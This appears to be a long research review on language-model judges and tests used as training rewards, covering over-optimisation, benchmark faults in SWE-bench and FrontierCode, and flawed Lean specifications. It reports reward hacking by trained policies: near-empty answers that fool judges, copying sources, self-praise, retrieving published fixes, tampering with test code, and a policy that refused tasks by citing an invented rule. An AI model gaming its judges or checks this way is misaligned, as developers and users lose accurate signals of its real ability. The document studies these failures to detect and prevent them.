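The study has other limits. The team did not repeat runs in a controlled way, so some of the gaps, especially the small ones, could be due to chance. Because of the cost, they never trained a policy with one of the reference judges, which might have done better than all twelve. On the legal and financial tasks, answers grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly the limit of 5,000, and the reference judges may reward length for the same bad reasons as the training judges. The policies had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence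 about whether a much stronger policy would find flaws that these ones missed.

### A judge also has to tell outputs apart

A judge can rank outputs perfectly and still train a model slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, showing that training is slow when the judge's scores vary little across the outputs that the policy is likely to write. Suppose a judge gives three typical answers 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499, and gives 1.0 to a brilliant answer that the policy almost never writes. The ranking may be flawless, but the typical answers' scores are so close together that they provide almost no training signal.

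Their first theorem says that the time needed to raise the true quality of the outputs by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$\text{Var}^{-1/3}$$

where Var is the average variance of the judge's scores at the start of training. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer. A second theorem shows that a perfectly accurate judge can be arbitrarily slower than one that ranks almost every pair of outputs wrongly. An inaccurate judge can still teach well if, for example, it scores one excellent output far above the rest and gets only the other comparisons wrong.

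Razin and colleagues also prove that the best judge for one policy may be a poor judge for another. For example, a judge that can tell a beginner's better essays from the worse ones might give every essay by a strong writer full marks.

The theorems show what can happen but not how often. They assume that training follows the exact direction of improvement instead of estimating it from samples, and the second also assumes a very simplified policy. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters nevertheless supported the theory. In some of them, a less accurate reward model with more varied scores trained a better policy than the true reward did. GRPO reduces the problem of scores that vary too little by dividing by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences within a group, but this doesn't help when the scores are identical.

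Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, which compared judges that marked each rubric criterion true or false with judges that rated it from 0 to 10. With five equally weighted criteria, true-or-false verdicts allow only six different rewards, so many outputs tie. Ratings reduced the ties in all eight settings, and the policies trained on them scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons. With GPT-OSS 20B as the judge, the policies trained on ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, even though the ratings agreed with the reference labels less often than the true-or-false verdicts did.

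Accuracy and usefulness sometimes went together. Zhang and colleagues also varied whether the judge explained its verdict before giving it, afterwards or not at all. Explaining afterwards produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings and the most accurate verdicts in five of eight. A weak judge that writes a mistaken explanation first may then choose a verdict to match it.

Most of the gains were small. The largest with GPT-OSS 20B was 3.2 points, and many were no bigger than the variation between repeated runs. The main policies had only 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters. The reference labels came from a majority vote of three models. One of them, GPT-OSS 120B, also scored the final policies, so a policy that learned to get high scores from models of that family would look better than it was.

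Two other studies of training with rubrics found similar results. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge built on a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained the best policy, although the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions were slightly more accurate. The larger judges scored more outputs near the ends of the scale, which left less variation in scores within each group of outputs. *QUBRIC* (2026) found a 32-billion-parameter judge competitive with a 235-billion-parameter judge and with a leading commercial model. The commercial model tended to reward longer answers.

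### When a better judge does help

A much more accurate judge usually trains a better policy. In their coding study, Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. The policy reached 90.0 with real tests, 87.1 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, and 70.4 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a small policy's accuracy on word problems stayed flat with a model judge and rose by 5.4 points with correct labels. For agents that operate a computer, *SeekJudge* (2026) reports a true gain of 9.5 points with the judge whose verdicts stayed closer to a rule-based check, and 5.1 points with a more lenient one.

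Small differences between judges often make no measurable difference to the models they train. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared two judges of mathematics, one of which was better at ranking answers and better calibrated. The policy trained with that judge scored 1.3 points higher, but the margin of error ran from 0.5 points lower to 3.1 points higher. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify, a model far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker, improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

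They also describe a mathematics study in which judges with at most 81% accuracy made the policy worse and judges with at least 92% improved it. A general threshold cannot lie between those figures, because several judges in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* improved the 8B policy with accuracy well below 81%. The two studies measured accuracy on different tasks and against different references, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

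A developer can use accuracy to rule out very weak judges, then run a short training trial with each of the rest and evaluate the resulting policies with something other than the judge that trained them. *Small Language Models as Judges* chose its judge this way. In Plesner and colleagues' setup, a full run with the 8B policy took about 24 GPU-hours, so trials are practical at that size. Trials with a small policy are a less reliable guide to a larger one, which may write outputs that the judge cannot tell apart or exploit the judge in a way that the smaller policy did not.

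## How do models learn to game a judge?

A policy learns to game a judge the same way it learns anything else. It occasionally writes an output that the judge overrates, and training makes such outputs more common. A second judge can often expose this, because its score falls while the training judge's score rises. In the more worrying cases, the second judge overrates the outputs too, so both scores rise.

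### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), before prompted language models became common as training judges. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised policies against the small models and checked the results with the large one.

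The small models' scores kept rising, but true quality, as measured by the large model, rose and then fell. This is called over-optimisation, an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

To express how far a policy had moved, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, which measures how much its probabilities for different outputs differ from those of the original policy. If $d$ is the square root of this divergence, true quality followed one curve when the judge picked the best of $n$ outputs and another in reinforcement learning:

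$$R_{\text{best of } n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

$R$ is the gain in true quality over the original policy. The $\alpha$ term is the improvement people want, and the $\beta$ term is the loss from the judge's errors, which grows faster as the policy moves away from the original.

With an $\alpha$ of 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.2, for example, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at a gain of 1.25, when the judge picks from about 1,400 outputs. Picking from 60,000 outputs gives a gain of 1.16, slightly less than picking from 100. Halving $\beta$ would double the height of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data on up to 1,000 outputs, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

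In reinforcement learning, a larger reward model lowered $\beta$ and left $\alpha$ almost unchanged, so quality peaked later and higher but still fell afterwards. More training data for the reward model also helped, though *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for its effect. Penalizing drift from the original policy had about the same effect as stopping training early. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between its two scores was no larger. This is some evidence against Qwen Team's view that stronger policies exploit a judge more, but it comes from only two small policies.

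Simple random noise in the judge's scores cannot explain the fall in true quality. If true quality follows a bell curve, and the noise is independent of quality and either follows a bell curve or stays within fixed limits, then quality rises more slowly than the score but never declines. A decline requires either noise with more extreme values or systematic errors that the policy can exploit.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on pairs of outputs without a separate reward model. A quadratic in $d$ fit about equally well, so the curve's rise and fall is better established than its exact formula.

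### An exploit that the reference judge missed

Gao and colleagues defined true quality as the large reward model's score, so their experiment could not detect an exploit that worked on both models. Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, ran into this problem in March 2026 when they applied a similar design to language-model judges.

The reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored outputs from 0 to 9, and judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters were trained on about 164,000 of these scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others first reasoned in writing, which they had learned by imitating the reference judge's reasoning. The trained judges were then used to train three policies for up to 1,200 steps, and the reference judge scored the policies' outputs on 1,000 new prompts.

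Judges that did not reason produced the familiar curve, in which the reference judge's score peaked and then fell while most policies eventually received the full 9 points from the judge that trained them. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but policies trained with judges of every size ended up gaming them severely. Penalizing policies for drifting from the starting model did not prevent this either.

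With reasoning judges, the reference judge's score kept rising as well, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. But when the researchers read the outputs of one policy, Llama 3.1 8B, they found that it had stopped doing the tasks. When asked for an essay about habits that lead to success, it refused and claimed that the platform did not allow it to write text. It then added an end-of-response marker, a comment praising the refusal as correct, and an invented rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The policy used this strategy consistently in the 100 or so outputs that the researchers checked.

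In preliminary runs, policies had produced outputs designed to win high scores, so the reference judge's instructions already included a rule against them. Liu and colleagues added rules against this specific pattern, but the reference judge still failed to detect it.

The policy also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which another judge, GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The researchers trained a second Llama policy with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of outputs, and it did even better:

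| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a single-score judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |

The second policy added its own requirements to the user's request and then met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as part of the request, which put the other model's answer at a disadvantage.

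Developers use a reference judge because they expect an exploit to work only on the judge the policy trained against. If the two judges' scores diverge, they know something is wrong. Here the scores did not diverge, and GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, also gave high marks. A falling reference score is therefore good evidence of gaming, but a rising one is much weaker evidence of improvement. Adding more reference judges may not help much, since Kohli found that judges from different companies share many errors. In this case, people discovered the exploit by reading the outputs.

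Agreement with the reference judge on a fixed test set did not predict which judges would lead to this result. The measure of agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does:

| Training judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's score for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics by the reference judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
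| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The last three rows suggest that imitating the reference judge mattered more than reasoning in itself. One explanation is that a judge that copies the reference judge's reasoning also copies its blind spots, so a trick that fools one also fools the other. Another is that simple tricks failed on these judges, and the policies kept training until they found one that works on almost any model. Judges that had learned from shorter reasoning also trained policies that the reference judge rated lower on average.

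The other two policies, both Qwen models, did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard, so an exploit does not always carry over to new judges. gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 date from 2025, and newer judges may detect this trick.

### Near-empty answers

Much simpler exploits can work even when the judge has the correct answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found one when a training run collapsed. Their judge, Qwen2.5 72B, received each question with its reference answer and only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched. The policy's outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and many contained only an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". Gupta and Joshi report that this phrase eventually made up 94% of the outputs.

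Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten near-empty answers, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution" in several languages. On a set of factual and common-sense questions, the judges accepted them at these rates:

| Judge | Average of the ten | Most successful one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
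| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

The larger Qwen judge was far more vulnerable to the exploit than the smaller one, possibly because a capable judge solves the problem itself and accepts the response when its own solution matches the reference answer. Removing the question from the judge's instructions made the exploit much less effective, which fits this explanation. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably help and sometimes made the judge more vulnerable.

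### Copying the sources

Some exploits produce outputs that look respectable. Many question-answering systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they retrieve documents and then write an answer based on them. Judges of these systems often measure faithfulness, the share of an answer's statements that the documents support. A system can get a perfect faithfulness score by copying the documents, even if the copied text doesn't answer the question.

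In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained such systems on simple word-matching measures of the qualities that these judges score. The systems learned to copy passages word for word. Their average accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers, fell from 51% to 21%, counting only answers that a system stated itself. A faithfulness judge would still have rated the copied text highly. The widely used RAGAS faithfulness score also gave no result for 28% to 41% of answers from systems that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% before training, so its averages left out many of the answers that most needed checking.

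Penalizing format, a common fix, made the copying worse. In a controlled comparison over six matched sets of runs, the copy rate was 0.27 when Nagori only cleaned the text and 0.99 with the format penalty. Accuracy fell when the copied text replaced the answer, but when the system stated its answer before copying, the answer remained intact and the copied text only added clutter.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, explain why training favours copying. If a share $\rho$ of sentences is copied, and the documents support a share $s_c$ of copied sentences and $s_a$ of those the model writes itself, the faithfulness reward is

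$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

Copied sentences are nearly always supported, so $s_c$ is larger than $s_a$, and every extra copied sentence raises the reward. If 95% of copied sentences and 80% of the sentences the model writes itself are supported, going from 40% copied to all copied raises the reward from 0.86 to 0.95, even though the model's own writing is no more reliable.

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 9B on this reward, first with plain GRPO and then with one of two common defences:

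| | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with drift penalty | GRPO with copying penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness reward | 87.1 | 98.9 | 92.3 | 92.0 |
| Text copied | 38.8% | 72.8% | 39.2% | 11.8% |
| Words per answer | 74 | 14 | 60 | 37 |
| Questions refused | 6.1% | 0.0% | 14.7% | 64.5% |
| Match with known answers | 45.5% | 27.6% | 41.8% | 20.2% |

Each defence stopped or reduced the copying, but the policy then avoided unsupported statements in another way. With the copying penalty, it refused most questions, and two-thirds of its sentences were so empty that the question alone supported them. Both defences left the policy worse at answering questions than before training, even though its reward had gone up.

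GRPO makes gaming hard to avoid because it gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage. Among the sentences whose probability changed, GRPO raised it for 72% of the copied ones and 76% of the original, well-supported ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Pham and colleagues had more success when they rewarded sentences separately and gave no credit for copied or empty ones.

### Planting a bias and timing its discovery

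Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built CHERRL, a testbed with deliberately planted biases, to study which biases a policy finds and when. One judge scores each output against a rubric. A second checks only for a planted feature, such as self-praise or certain words, and adds a bonus of 0.5 if it finds the feature. The policy trains on the total. The researchers count gaming as having begun when the gap between the total and the rubric score passes a threshold and the feature is also common among high-scoring outputs.

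Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B with four different biases on two sets of tasks, and it learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight combinations, after between 68 and 478 steps. To explain why the time varied, they calculated an odds ratio for each feature over the first 60 steps, before any gaming. A ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in outputs that did the task well than in those that did it badly.

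| Tasks | Odds ratio | Gaming began at step |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health questions | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | 0.57 | 460 |

On both sets of tasks, the policy found a bias sooner if the feature it favored tended to accompany good work. This makes sense because training reinforces good outputs, and the feature spreads with them. However, there were only six runs, and the features also differed in other ways, such as how common they were at the start.

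How soon a policy finds a flaw in the judge and how much harm follows are separate matters. A feature that accompanies good work may spread early yet do limited damage. This is compatible with the result in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, where the most destructive trigger phrase tended to occur in bad outputs.

After the policy found a bias, the planted feature usually became at least 40% more common within 100 steps. The policy was slower to exploit a bias towards a rigid output format, probably because the format was hard to produce. When asked directly for each feature, the untrained model produced the format in 66% of attempts and the other three features in at least 95%.

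Exploiting a planted bias sometimes lowered the policy's score by more than training without one had raised it. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. It scored 36.1 after training with a bias towards self-praise, and 43.2 and 44.4 with the two other biases that it exploited. Scores on Arena-Hard did not always fall. The policy that learned self-praise on the instruction-following tasks scored 10.5 there, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without a bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge has some of the planted biases itself, which would be a milder version of what happened to Liu and colleagues.

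### What decides whether a policy finds a flaw

Training can reinforce a trick only if the policy sometimes writes it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) therefore tries to predict gaming from how often the policy uses a trick and how often the judge accepts it. If a policy writes 250 outputs per step, 4% of them use a trick, and the judge accepts the trick 10% of the time, the trick is rewarded once per step on average. Over 300 steps that makes about 300 rewards, roughly the number a policy in the same study had received by the time it exploited a deliberately flawed judge. Both rates can be measured before training, but only for tricks that somebody has thought of.

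The exploit also has to earn more reward than doing the task properly. In a pilot experiment on writing database queries, *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (2026) planted a table of saved answers that the policy could read instead of working out the query. Outputs that read the table earned an average reward of 0.65, while other outputs earned 0.88. The policy's use of the table fell from 16.9% of test outputs at the start to 2.1% after 60 steps of training.

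An exploit that would lower a policy's reward on easy problems can raise it on hard ones. GPT-4o, for example, accepted the most successful near-empty answer 29% of the time. A policy that solves 80% of problems would lose reward by switching to that answer, but one that solves 10% would gain. Developers whose judge has known weaknesses therefore have a reason to avoid problems far beyond the policy's ability.

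Exploits that work on many prompts are more dangerous than those that work on one. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with a judge that accepted some wrong answers. When the judge accepted a particular wrong answer on only a few problems, what the network learned from the other problems helped suppress it. This protection weakened as the judge accepted the same wrong answer on more problems, and eventually disappeared. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found a similar difference with trivia questions. Policies memorised a judge's mistakes about single answers, but when the judge was wrong about a whole category of answers, they also exploited this on questions they had not seen in training.

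Some flaws in a judge give a policy nothing to exploit. For example, adding two points to every output's score leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested seven kinds of flawed judge on a task where a program could compute the correct score exactly, and found that flaws were harmless if the judge still ranked the outputs correctly. One of the harmless judges was a language model, so using a model as the judge does not make gaming inevitable. But the judge must also correctly rank the outputs that the policy writes later in training, and a test before training cannot fully establish that it will.

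Chance also plays a part. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Li and colleagues in which the same training set-up collapsed in five of ten runs on mathematics problems, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a policy that made no progress for about 400 steps, then suddenly had about 95% of its answers judged correct. A simple search of its outputs for the correct answers showed that the gain was not real. No other combination of model and training data in those experiments behaved this way, so a developer who had tried only one of the others would have seen no sign that the judge could be gamed.

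## Why does software have the same problem when it can be tested?

Running a program shows what it does, but somebody still has to decide what it should do. Tests and formal proofs enforce that decision more consistently than a language model does. But if the decision is incomplete or wrong, bad programs pass and good ones fail. Recent audits found such faults in about 30% of the tasks in one leading coding benchmark and half of the formal specifications in another.

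### The test oracle problem

A test runs a program on some input and compares the result with the correct one. Software engineers call the source of the correct result a test oracle, and they call the difficulty of finding one the oracle problem. For a sorting function, a few lines of code can act as the oracle, because the output must contain the same items as the input in ascending order. A program that calculates income tax is harder to test because the correct amount has to come from a person who understands the tax law, or from another program that may contain the same mistake. Some checks need less knowledge, since a crash is almost always wrong and an update should usually leave existing features working. But neither check shows that a new feature does what its users wanted.

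Many coding benchmarks use past human work as the oracle. SWE-bench, one of the best known, uses problems that users reported to open-source projects and programmers later fixed. An AI agent receives the report and the code from before the fix. Its change counts as correct if it passes the tests that came with the human fix.

Qwen Team builds training tasks in much the same way, and automatically checks that the tests fail before the fix and pass after it. This shows that the tests can distinguish those two versions of the code, but not how they handle the thousands of other versions a policy will write during training.

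### Wrong code that passes and right code that fails

Suppose somebody asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list, and tests it on two lists:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best

assert largest([3, 8, 5]) == 8
assert largest([7]) == 7
```

Both tests pass, but the function is wrong. For the list −4, −2 it returns 0, which is not in the list, because it starts from 0 and never finds anything larger. The tests miss this error because neither uses a list of only negative numbers.

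OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a real example of the opposite error. The task was to make a tool that draws diagrams of Python code take account of type hints, the notes in which programmers record what kind of value a variable holds. Shortened a little, one line near the top of the test file reads:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation
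```

The original programmer happened to write a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. If an agent solves the problem with a function of any other name, Python cannot find `get_annotation`, and the solution fails before any test runs.

Several studies that Gupta and Joshi cite show how common these errors are. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, 80 times as many tests, measured success rates fell by up to 29%. On a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an attacker that kept revising deliberately wrong fixes produced one that passed the tests in 28.5% of cases.

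Adding tests can also create new errors. In one study, 61.9% of the extra tests that a language model wrote were defective and rejected even the reference fix. On MBPP, another set of short problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected, but on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong.

### What maintainers would accept

The maintainers who look after a software project may reject code even when it is correct. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) cites experiments by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, in which models with high benchmark scores often wrote changes that maintainers would not accept.

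In the largest of these, from March 2026, four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks, along with 47 of the original human fixes. They weren't told which changes came from people. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had already merged all of them. The researchers therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would get 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the automated score, and about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

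Only part of the 24-point gap comes from errors in the tests. Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code, but others worked and were rejected for being verbose or not matching the project's style, which the tests do not measure. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a change after a maintainer's comments. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so the gap may be different for current ones.

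Qwen Team argues that judges fall behind as models improve. If so, the gap between automated scores and maintainers' acceptance should widen over time. Acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the scores, but the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when the researchers counted only models that were the best available at their release. The study is therefore good evidence of a gap but only weak evidence that it is growing.

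### Two benchmarks that OpenAI stopped recommending

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove unfair tasks from SWE-bench. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. It later audited the tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and in February 2026 it reported serious faults in most of them. It then audited a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and described the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

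| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks examined closely | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that an automatic filter flagged |
| Engineers per task | At least six | Five |
| Faulty tasks | 82 | 249 |
| Share of the whole benchmark | At least 16% | 34% |

In 35.5% of the 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the tests required particular details of the original fix, as with `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description left out. One such task came from a change to SymPy, a mathematics library, that fixed three bugs in one function. The task described only one bug, but the tests covered all three, so models often failed after making the requested fix.

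These figures are consistent with a smaller check in the maintainer study, in which maintainers looked at failed attempts on 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid fix. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely to turn up. For the same reason, its first audit provides little evidence about tests that are too lenient.

The faults also favoured models that had seen the answers. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce details of some tasks or their original fixes, which are public and had ended up in training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter name that the description never gave, so a solver working only from the description would have failed. The model's written reasoning showed that it was reproducing the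 name from a later release of the software. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

Within eight months, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then had AI agents investigate the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 that were broken. Engineers working in parallel found 249. The engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

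If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. It could do so where the tests are too lenient, or where it guesses or remembers an unstated requirement. A high score on such a benchmark therefore partly reflects lenient tests, guessing and memory.

### Grading whether a change is fit to merge

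FrontierCode is an attempt to measure what maintainers care about. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 open-source developers write tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Every task has blocking criteria, and a change that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

Lu and colleagues describe several kinds of check:

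- **Adapted tests.** A language model can adjust the tests to the names that a solution uses, which should prevent failures like the one over `get_annotation`. The tests then run as ordinary software.
- **Tests of the agent's tests.** Any tests that the agent writes must fail on the original, faulty code. If they pass there, they do not detect the fault.
- **Limits on scope.** A program checks which files the agent changed and how many lines it added.
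- **Code review by a model.** A language model assesses qualities such as readability and fit with the project's conventions.

One of their tasks shows what tests of behaviour can miss. The developers of a C++ project wanted every warning to go through a single new function. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the others directly. The user sees the same text either way, so comparing outputs could not distinguish this solution from a correct one. But if somebody later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each would go there. A blocking criterion rejects this solution.

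Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria than the previous version. Many of these criteria require thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in a second place the request does not mention. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version.

For 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Reviewers often found that the merged code mishandled unusual cases, and an AI agent found a security hole in one project's published code. These findings cast doubt on the usual way of grading solutions in coding benchmarks, because tests written to match a human fix can carry over its mistakes.

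FrontierCode also has problems. Cognition said in June that it had no plans to publish the tasks, which prevents models from memorising them but also prevents outsiders from auditing them as OpenAI audited SWE-bench. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer errors than on other benchmarks, but they apply the figure to false positives in one place and to both false positives and false negatives in another. Part of each score also depends on a language-model judge, which has the same weaknesses here as in other uses.

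### Passing the tests by finding the answer

Faulty tests can also mislead a policy in training, and Qwen Team tried two remedies on tasks built from real software projects. The first was an AI agent that could read the code and run commands, and it judged whether each task's instructions were clear and whether the tests matched them. Some instructions referred to private discussions that no agent could read, and some tests expected the output to repeat a spelling mistake from the original code.

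This agent agreed with human labels more closely on whether instructions were clear than on whether the tests matched the instructions, a judgment that requires working out everything the tests cover. After the team filtered out poor tasks, training gave better results on two of three benchmarks and similar results on the third. Tasks the policy had never solved were faulty much more often than tasks it usually solved, so some tasks that look too hard may simply be broken.

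The second remedy was a monitor of the policy's behaviour. A policy can pass perfectly good tests by finding the published fix. The team had already removed later changes from each project's history and turned off internet access where a task did not need it, but shortcuts remained:

| Behaviour during training | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | | 60.0% |
| Retrieved a copy of the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
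| Looked up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Searched the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampered with the code that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |

Only the first two were associated with an above-average pass rate. The others may have failed because the team had blocked them, or because the policy tried them mostly on hard tasks.

The monitor recorded every command, file and web page that the policy used, and reduced the reward when it recognised a suspicious pattern. Another AI agent regularly searched recent attempts for new tricks, which the team added to the list. These are the averages over three versions of SWE-bench after training, with the first row calculated from the other two:

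| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.79% | 61.09% |
| Passed, with a shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed, without a shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |

The monitor lowered the policy's test pass rate, so a developer who saw only the pass rates would have chosen the policy trained without it, which used shortcuts in two-fifths of its successes.

Qwen Team credits both remedies for the improvement, but only the monitor varies in the table's comparison. The monitor also decided which successes counted as clean, so if the policy learned a trick that the monitor could not recognise, the resulting successes would appear in the last row. The 20-point rise may also overstate how much the policy's skill improved, since the unmonitored policy might have solved some of those tasks without looking up the answer. An independent review of the solutions counted as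 clean would help settle both questions.

### Formal proof needs a specification

A test covers one input at a time, but a formal proof can show that a program behaves correctly on every possible input. A programmer writes a specification in a language such as Lean, stating precisely what the program must do. A person or a model then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and Lean's kernel checks every step of the proof.

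The proof is only as useful as the specification. Suppose $f$ is a sorting function, and the specification requires only that its output be in order:

$$\text{for every list } x,\quad f(x) \text{ is in ascending order}$$

A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and Lean will accept a proof that it does. The specification also has to state that $f(x)$ contains the same items as $x$, each the same number of times. The kernel cannot detect the omission, because it has no information about what the programmer wanted.

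Mathematics often avoids this difficulty because the statement to be proved is short and mathematicians agree on what it means. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that fits on one line. To rely on a Lean proof of such a statement, someone only has to check that the Lean version of the statement, and the definitions it uses, mean what mathematicians mean by them. They don't have to read the proof itself, however long it is.

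Less famous results need more of this checking. *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) describes a large geometry proof that AI agents wrote in Lean, relying partly on published results. To look for mistakes in how the agents had stated those results, the researchers gave a GPT-6 Astra agent several hours to prove something that should have been out of reach, or to find a counterexample to one of the results. It did not manage the proof, but it found false claims in two of the published sources. The researchers then had the sources proved in Lean one by one and checked the main statements by hand.

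A formal statement can look right but be vacuous. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a Lean version of a result about the zeros of certain functions. It appeared faithful to the original when translated back into ordinary mathematical language, but two of its assumptions contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the proof established nothing. The project now replaces each theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions are probably contradictory.

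### How often formal statements are wrong

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five sets of mathematical problems that developers use to test AI systems in Lean. Its automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings across about 10,000 problems. For 398 of the warnings, the computer could prove the statement was faulty, for example because it was false or empty. Neither number is an error rate, since many warnings are false alarms and the audit counted 13 overlapping versions of the five sets. One set, ProverBench, accounts for 208 of the 398, mostly because its files listed statements as axioms, which a solver can cite without proving them.

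Some faults come from Lean's own conventions. Dividing by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 if both are natural numbers. A formula copied exactly from a textbook can therefore mean something different in Lean.

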